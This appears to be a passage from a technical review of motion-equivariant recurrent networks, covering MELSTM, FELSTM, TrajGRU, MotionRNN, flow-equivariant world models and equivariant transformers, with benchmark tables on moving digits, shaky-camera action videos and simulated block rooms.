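The theorem concerns a motion of the whole picture. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues extend it to local motions, in which each object moves in its own way. They assume that the model's response to a sum of objects is the sum of its responses to each, so Φ[a + b] = Φ[a] + Φ[b]. If a moves by ψ and b moves by χ, the response is Φ[ψ·a] + Φ[χ·b], which equals ψ·Φ[a] + χ·Φ[b] because the model is motion equivariant.

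Each step is valid, but networks with gates do not satisfy the assumption. Even a single tanh breaks it, since tanh(0.5 + 0.5) is 0.76 and tanh(0.5) + tanh(0.5) is 0.92. There is also a deeper conflict. A continuous model that satisfied the assumption for all inputs would be linear, and a linear motion equivariant model cannot remember where anything was:

1. Take a motion that leaves every frame before t alone and shifts frame t by some distance.
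2. The output at time t must shift by that distance as a whole.
3. In a linear model, the earlier frames make a separate contribution to this output, and that contribution has not changed because those frames have not.
4. The contribution must therefore equal its own shifted copy, for every distance. Only a map with the same value everywhere does so.

The extension assumes a linear model, so it does not apply to MELSTM, which uses the current frame to determine where its memory goes. This makes the memory useful, but it also makes the model nonlinear.

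Slots can still follow objects separately in practice. If two digits are far apart, small filters respond to each one on its own, and the gates can learn to clear the trail that one digit leaves in the other's slot, though nothing guarantees that they will. The data must also have the symmetry. Wang notes that when objects interact, only transformations of the whole scene remain symmetries, so the network has to learn to handle new relative arrangements.

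### Predicting two digits

Hosseinzadeh and colleagues compared MELSTM with a ConvLSTM and with FELSTM, the gated version of the velocity bank. In their test, two handwritten digits move on a 36-by-36 grid that wraps around, each at a whole-number velocity of up to two pixels per frame along each axis. A digit keeps its velocity for three to six frames and then gets a new one at random, usually a neighbouring velocity but sometimes any other. After 15 frames the velocities stop changing, and the network predicts the next ten frames.

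Each network has 47,681 weights. The ConvLSTM keeps one copy of its memory, FELSTM keeps 25 (one for each velocity), and MELSTM keeps two. Over five training runs, MELSTM reached the lowest error, and it trained about six times faster per epoch than FELSTM.

The gap was widest on long predictions. When the networks continued for 85 frames instead of ten, MELSTM's error was on average 37 times lower than FELSTM's, and it was lower on 99.7 per cent of frames. In the published examples, the ConvLSTM's digits collapse almost at once and FELSTM's break up late in the sequence, while MELSTM's stay sharp. As in Keller's long predictions, the videos repeat, in this case after at most 36 frames. The frozen velocities also matter, because MELSTM's estimate describes the latest movement and could not be used to predict a later change in velocity.

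Much of FELSTM's difficulty starts at the freeze. When a digit changed velocity one frame before the freeze, FELSTM's error on the first predicted frame was about 2.5 times its error on sequences whose velocities had been steady for at least four frames. The change did not measurably increase MELSTM's error, although MELSTM had only that one frame from which to infer the new velocity.

Hosseinzadeh and colleagues then tested the trained networks on other patterns of motion. They describe each pattern by ρ, the average image error from assuming that the last velocity continues, divided by the error from assuming that the digit stands still. They use ρ(1 − ρ) as a rough estimate of how much a velocity change hurts the bank's performance.

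| Motion before the freeze | Share of frames with a change | Average size of a change (pixels) | ρ | ρ(1 − ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| As in training | 0.16 | 1.4 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Very frequent small changes | 0.66 | 1.0 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Frequent large changes | 0.45 | 2.0 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Frequent, larger changes | 0.50 | 2.4 | 0.63 | 0.23 |
| Nearly random | 0.74 | 2.4 | 0.93 | 0.07 |

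When velocities seldom change, the bank seldom has to start again in a new channel, and when they are nearly random, the memory it abandons is of little use. At rates in between, the bank loses evidence that would have helped. FELSTM's extra error compared with the ConvLSTM was greatest in the fourth row, negligible in the first, second and last, and almost the same in the third and fifth, although those two motions look quite different. In a separate test that varied only how often velocities change, FELSTM's error rose to as much as 3.45 times its error on the training motion, while MELSTM's stayed within one per cent.

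A stronger bank than FELSTM may have been possible here. The equal weight counts imply that FELSTM ran without a filter that passes memory from one velocity channel to another, since such a filter would add weights. Keller's bank handled colliding digits better with one, so a bank that included it would have been a fairer comparison, though the network would have been larger.

The task also suits MELSTM unusually well. There are two digits and two slots, and the digits keep their shape and move by whole numbers of pixels on a grid that wraps around, so phase correlation can find the shift exactly. The experiments include no scene with more objects than slots.

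### Digits that only motion reveals

The second experiment is the task mentioned earlier in which each frame looks like pure noise. A digit-shaped window shows one random texture, the area around it shows another, and each texture moves with its own changing velocity. An ordinary convolutional network that sees only one frame names the digit correctly 12.2 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for guessing. The noise must be independent from pixel to pixel to hide the digit in a single frame. When Hosseinzadeh and colleagues blurred the textures slightly, the digit's outline became visible in a single frame, and the same network's accuracy rose to as much as 36 per cent.

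A memory that moves with the digit makes the digit visible. Suppose the memory adds 15 frames, and each texture has a standard deviation of 1. At each point inside the digit, it adds the same texture value 15 times, so the sums have a standard deviation of 15. Outside the digit, it adds a different background value each time, as long as the digit and the background move at different velocities, so the sums have a standard deviation of about √15, or 3.9. The digit appears as a region of large values, positive and negative.

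FELSTM and MELSTM both solved the task. MELSTM was slightly more accurate, with two copies of the memory to FELSTM's 25. The ConvLSTM did better than guessing in only some training runs. FELSTM lost accuracy when velocities changed more often than in training and when the textures moved faster than its fastest channel. MELSTM stayed accurate in both tests, and also when the velocity jumps were larger.

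The main MELSTM results here come from the version that pairs peaks with slots by the nearest previous velocity, which is not equivariant to every motion. Slot tracking, which is equivariant to every motion, scored about one percentage point lower. The argument about local motions would not apply here even to a linear network, because the digit covers the background as it moves, so the image is not a sum of two objects.

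### Actions under a shaking camera

The last experiment again uses the KTH videos of people walking, boxing or waving. Keller had added a constant drift to them, but Hosseinzadeh and colleagues shake the frames along a sine wave on each axis, rounded to whole pixels. In training, the shake has an amplitude of at most two pixels and moves the picture at most one pixel per step along each axis, so FELSTM's nine channels cover every velocity that occurs. The test includes amplitudes of up to eight pixels, and the fastest shake moves the 32-pixel-wide picture by 11 pixels between frames.

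With a still camera, the three networks were about equally accurate, so moving the memory did not make the actions themselves easier to recognise. As the shake grew, the ConvLSTM and FELSTM lost accuracy, even within the range of the training shakes. Under large, slow shakes their accuracy fell close to chance. MELSTM kept its still-camera accuracy throughout. FELSTM gained little from having all the right velocities, because each channel moves at one velocity and the shake's velocity keeps changing.

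MELSTM took 3.8 seconds per epoch to train, compared with 1.3 for the ConvLSTM and 9.1 for FELSTM. Each network had three training runs, all tested on the same 472 clips of five people.

The comparison leaves out two methods that might have done as well. One is an ordinary network trained on large shakes. In Keller's drift experiment, a 3D CNN trained with fresh random motion at every step nearly matched the velocity bank. The other is stabilising the video before passing it to a ConvLSTM. The added shake moves the whole picture by whole pixels and wraps it around at the edges, so phase correlation between frames should be able to undo most of it. The comparison also omits TrajGRU and MotionRNN, two earlier recurrent networks that learn from data how to move their memories.

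A real shaking camera would be harder to handle because it blurs the picture, brings new scenery in at the edges, and causes fractional shifts that require interpolation. Near objects also shift further than distant ones, so the background may not have a single velocity. The estimator could be trained to deal with some of this. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues suggest applying phase correlation to learned features instead of raw pixels, which would still meet the condition, but they have so far tested only the fixed version.

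## Does moving the memory work beyond small recurrent networks?

Some recurrent networks learned to move their memory years before Keller's theory, although their design doesn't guarantee equivariance. More recently, researchers have used moving memories in world models and transformers, with larger networks and scenes that are harder than drifting digits.

### Memories that follow a learned flow field

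A convolutional filter reads the old memory at the same offsets everywhere. This works when the whole picture shifts, but not when it rotates. In a storm that rotates anticlockwise, rain to the right of the centre moves up and rain to the left moves down, so the memory has to move in different directions at different places.

For this problem Shi, Gao and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Precipitation Nowcasting*, designed TrajGRU, a gated recurrent network that chooses where to read its memory:

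1. A small convolutional subnetwork takes the new frame and the old hidden state and returns a set of offsets for every position.
2. At each position, the network reads the old hidden state at the points given by the offsets, interpolating between grid points.
3. It weights and adds these values, and the gates combine the result with the new frame.

Shi and colleagues first tested moving the memory on videos of three digits that move, turn and change size and brightness. Their network, TrajGRU, had 4.77 million weights. Its prediction error was 13 per cent lower than that of a convolutional network with the same number of weights and five-by-five recurrent filters. The difference was many times the variation between training runs.

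The gain was smaller on rainfall radar from Hong Kong, where the networks saw five images taken six minutes apart and forecast the next two hours. An error measure that gives more weight to heavy rain fell by only 2.3 per cent, from 5,951 to 5,816. Shi and colleagues scored forecasts of rain of at least 30 millimetres per hour by dividing correct forecasts by the total of correct forecasts, misses and false alarms. TrajGRU scored 0.186 and the convolutional network 0.178. The convolutional network scored only 0.071 when its training gave heavy rain no extra weight, so that weighting mattered far more than the moving memory. A traditional method that estimates how the rain is moving and carries it onward scored 0.107. Moving the rain correctly is only part of the task, because rain also forms and dies out.

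*MotionRNN* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2021) instead adds a motion module between the layers of existing recurrent networks. The module moves features as they pass from one layer to the next. The offset at each position is the sum of a fast-changing part and a trend. At every step, the trend moves halfway towards the previous total offset, so if that offset stays at 2, the trend goes from 0 to 1, 1.5 and 1.75. Each layer's own memory from the previous step stays in place, so MotionRNN only partly moves its memory.

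The table shows results on videos of people, radar images from Shanghai, and digits that move, turn and change size. PredRNN is a recurrent network that also passes memory between its layers. The radar column gives the same kind of score as for Hong Kong, for the strongest echoes. Lower is better in the other two columns, which use different units.

| Network | Error on human motion | Score on strong radar echoes | Error on digits |
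|---|---|---|---|
| ConvLSTM | 50.4 | 0.560 | 47.0 |
| ConvLSTM with motion module | 44.3 | 0.586 | 44.4 |
| PredRNN | 48.4 | 0.581 | 35.6 |
| PredRNN with motion module | 34.2 | 0.623 | 25.1 |
| TrajGRU | 42.2 | 0.484 | 109 |

The module helped in every case, and it added only 9 per cent to the number of weights in PredRNN. Part of the gain comes from a shortcut in MotionRNN that carries features past each layer. This shortcut alone reduced PredRNN's error on human motion by 12 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for the full design. TrajGRU beat the ConvLSTM on human motion but did worse on radar, and its error on the digits was more than twice as large. These mixed results may mean that learned offsets depend heavily on how the network is trained.

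### Why a learned flow field gives no guarantee

For exact motion equivariance, learned offsets must meet the same condition as MELSTM's velocity estimate. If the input moves one position further between two frames, every offset must change by one. TrajGRU's subnetwork has two convolutions with five-by-five filters, so each offset depends only on the frame and the memory within four positions. Suppose a small dot jumps 10 positions in one video and 11 in another. At the dot's new position, the subnetwork receives the same dot and the same empty stretch of memory both times, so it returns the same offsets, although they should differ by one. Layers on a coarser grid have a longer reach in pixels, but it is still limited.

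For smaller jumps, the subnetwork receives enough information to find the right offset. But it has to learn to do so, and what it learns may not work at speeds it wasn't trained on. TrajGRU also receives each pixel's coordinates as an extra input, so it isn't guaranteed to be equivariant even to static shifts.

For weather, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues suggest going beyond shifts to smooth deformations, where the memory moves along a velocity field that varies from place to place, as in TrajGRU. The convolutions would also have to change, because filtering a stretched picture doesn't give the same result as stretching the filtered picture. They suggest approximating suitable layers by first aligning each image to a standard form, but they have not tested this.

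Nobody seems to have compared TrajGRU or MotionRNN directly with the equivariant networks. Much video prediction research has since moved to diffusion transformers, which generate frames by gradually removing noise. *Flow Equivariant World Models*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, calls diffusion transformers the dominant approach and uses them as its main baselines.

### A memory for what the agent cannot see

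A world model predicts what an agent will observe next, given its actions. The agent usually sees only part of its surroundings, and a diffusion transformer attends to a limited window of recent frames. If an object has been out of view for longer than that window, the model has no record of it and may generate a different object in its place when the agent turns back.

*Flow Equivariant World Models* replaces the window with a memory that acts as a map of the whole scene, centred on the agent. It has several velocity channels, like the FERNN's, and follows the update

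hₜ₊₁(ν) = T(aₜ)⁻¹ ψ₁(ν)·U[hₜ(ν); E[fₜ, hₜ](ν)].

From the inside out, the update works as follows:

1. The encoder E combines the new frame fₜ with the memory and returns new content for the part of the map in view.
2. U writes this content into that part of the map and leaves the rest unchanged.
3. ψ₁(ν) moves everything in channel ν by one step at velocity ν, including the parts out of view.
4. T(aₜ)⁻¹ undoes the agent's action aₜ. If the agent steps to the right, the map moves to the left. If the agent turns, the map rotates and the channels change places, since a block that was moving away from the agent may now be moving sideways.

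Suppose an agent on a line can see two places to either side, and U adds each frame to the memory. An object moves one place to the right per frame. After frame 1, the agent jumps five places to the left, and after frame 3 it jumps back. The last two columns show the memory just before each frame arrives, in positions relative to the agent.

| Frame | Agent | Object | Object relative to agent | Channel +1 | Channel 0 |
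|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | empty | empty |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 at −1 | 1 at −2 |
| 2 | −5 | 0 | 5 (out of view) | 2 at 5 | 1 at 3 and 4 |
| 3 | −5 | 1 | 6 (out of view) | 2 at 6 | 1 at 3 and 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 at 2 | 1 at −2 and −1 |

Channel +1 has the object in the right place throughout, even though the agent doesn't see it in frames 2 and 3. Channel 0 undoes the agent's jumps but not the object's movement, so when the agent returns, that channel still has the object where the agent last saw it. If the memory did not undo the jumps, channel +1 would put the object at 0 and 1 in frames 2 and 3, where the agent can see there is nothing.

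Neural Map, a 2017 network for navigation, already had a version that shifted its memory map according to the agent's actions. That version corresponds to the new model without velocity channels.

The equivariance proof covers only scenes that the agent sees completely. With a partial view, exact equivariance to motion of the whole scene is impossible, because the motion can bring an object into view that the agent would otherwise never see. The memory then contains that object, and moving a memory formed without the motion cannot add it. The proof also requires an equivariant encoder that writes the same content into every channel.

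### Digits in a world larger than the view

The first benchmark has five digits moving at constant velocity, up to two pixels per frame along each axis, in a 50-by-50-pixel world that wraps around. The agent sees a 32-by-32 window, which jumps by a random amount of up to ten pixels along each axis at every step. The networks receive 50 frames and the later actions. They train on predicting the next 20 frames and are tested on predicting the next 150. The table gives mean squared errors in thousandths.

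| Network | 20 frames | 150 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Without velocity channels | 4.1 | 33 |
| Without undoing the agent's movement | 123 | 132 |
| Ordinary recurrent network with actions as an extra input | 113 | 136 |
| Diffusion transformer | 145 | 211 |
| Diffusion transformer with a state-space memory | 128 | 169 |

The diffusion transformer had a higher error than an all-black prediction because it generated digit-like shapes in the wrong places. Compressing and decompressing the images accounts for about 20 thousandths of its error, so the rest must come from the prediction itself.

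Undoing the agent's movement matters most here, partly because the test is hard without it. A network that doesn't receive the actions can't predict where a randomly jumping window will go next. The ordinary recurrent network receives them, but its three-by-three recurrent filter can move the memory by only one pixel per step. The full model also has built-in information that the others lack: the size of the world, how it wraps around, and exactly how each action shifts the view.

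When the digits stand still, the velocity channels increase the model's error. In that version of the test, the full model had an error of 4.7 thousandths after 150 frames, compared with 0.04 thousandths for the model without them.

### Moving blocks in a three-dimensional room

In the second benchmark, the agent moves through a simulated square room with six to ten coloured blocks. The blocks move at constant velocity and bounce off the walls. The agent can turn left or right by 90 degrees, step forward or do nothing. It sees the room in perspective, as a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels.

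The memory is a flat, top-down map of the room with 32 by 32 cells and five velocity channels. A transformer encoder combines the image with the map cells in the agent's wedge-shaped field of view, and a second transformer generates the next image from those cells. The model has about 10 million weights, more than the FERNNs in the earlier experiments but few for a video model.

All the networks in the table received 70 frames and then predicted 70 or 210 more. The full model was trained to predict 90 frames. Errors are again in thousandths. DreamerV3 is a recurrent world model whose memory has no spatial layout.

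| Network | Moving blocks, 70 frames | Moving blocks, 210 frames | Still blocks, 70 frames | Still blocks, 210 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Without velocity channels | 7.6 | 9.6 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Without velocity channels or undoing the agent's movement | 9.6 | 12.6 | 15.2 | 15.8 |
| Diffusion transformer | 11.8 | 21.7 | 11.7 | 21.1 |
| Diffusion transformer with a state-space memory | 22.6 | 22.6 | 4.8 | 8.0 |
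| DreamerV3 | 16.4 | 16.5 | – | – |

Removing the velocity channels multiplies the error over 70 frames by about 13 when the blocks move but does not increase it when they stand still. This is the clearest evidence that the channels work as intended. The state-space memory similarly more than halved the diffusion transformer's error for still blocks but increased it for moving ones. The full model still outperformed the diffusion models on a version with varied textures and some spheres in place of blocks.

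The theorem no longer applies in this benchmark, because nothing forces the encoder, which turns a perspective image into a map, to be equivariant, and it writes different content into each channel. To measure whether training made the encoder equivariant, the researchers had a small network read the blocks' positions from the memory, then compared each position's movement between two frames with the block's true movement. The average discrepancy fell from 6.96 map cells before training to 0.22 after. The small network located blocks correctly 96 per cent of the time from the full model's memory and less than 1 per cent of the time from the diffusion models' inner layers, but the task was harder with those layers because they are organised by image position instead of by map position.

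Bounces violate the condition of constant velocity. A block can hit a wall while out of view, when the update only moves the memory along, so the network must account for the bounce while the block is still in view. It could do this by storing a mirror image of the block behind the wall, in the channel with the opposite velocity. The image would then enter the room at the moment the original left it.

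In a small planning test, an agent chose each action by trying every three-action sequence in the world model and taking the first action of the sequence that showed the most red pixels. Over eight episodes, its final distance from the best viewing position for the red block averaged 0.25 cells with the full model, 4.1 with the diffusion transformer and 6.2 with DreamerV3.

The researchers note that they tested only controlled settings, with rigid movements and actions whose effect on the view is known. But a robot's wheels slip, and people and animals change shape as they move. The map also has a fixed size, so it cannot grow as an agent explores. The researchers suggest a map of variable size and a more powerful image generator as steps towards handling driving and robotics data. Where the effect of an action is unknown, they suggest learning how it transforms the map.

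### Transformers

When an object moves, attention has to combine frames that show it at different positions. A layer can solve this problem by aligning the frames first, using a bank of velocities. For each velocity ν, the layer working on frame t shifts every earlier frame s by (t − s)ν places and then applies ordinary attention. A bump that visits positions 0, 1 and 2 in successive frames then appears at position 2 in all three frames of the ν = +1 channel.

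If the whole video gains a velocity μ, frame s moves by a further sμ. Its total movement in channel ν is

(t − s)ν + sμ = tμ + (t − s)(ν − μ).

The term tμ is the same for all frames. So if attention is equivariant to static shifts, the output of channel ν is the old output of channel ν − μ, shifted by tμ. This is essentially the FERNN's rule. It requires running attention once for each velocity.

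At an ICML workshop in 2026, Khaliliya and Keller introduced a transformer that is provably flow equivariant. They report that it generalises as expected from a built-in symmetry.

Hosseinzadeh and colleagues propose, but have not built, a transformer that extends the idea to motion with changing velocity by using an estimated movement in place of a bank. To let frame t attend to frame s, it would move the keys and values of frame s by the estimated transport Tₜₛ between the two frames. If the input gains a motion ψ, the factors of ψₛ cancel as in the proof for MELSTM, so the transported keys and values move by ψₜ, just like the query from frame t.

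### State-space models

The linear update of a state-space model lets a computer process a long sequence in parallel instead of frame by frame. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues list world models and transformers as extensions of the FERNN but don't mention a flow equivariant state-space model, and there seems to be no published test of one so far. The state-space memory in the world-model experiments was an ordinary one that did not move with the blocks.

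In principle the construction carries over easily. With velocity channels, the update becomes

hₜ₊₁(ν) = ψ₁(ν)·A hₜ(ν) + B fₜ.

A shift is linear, so each channel is still a state-space model, with ψ₁(ν)A in place of A. Its updates would remain parallel, even with the agent's known movements.

Estimating velocities from pairs of frames before running the model could preserve the advantage. Slot tracking would lose it, because it needs the hidden state at every step and the network would again have to process the frames one at a time.
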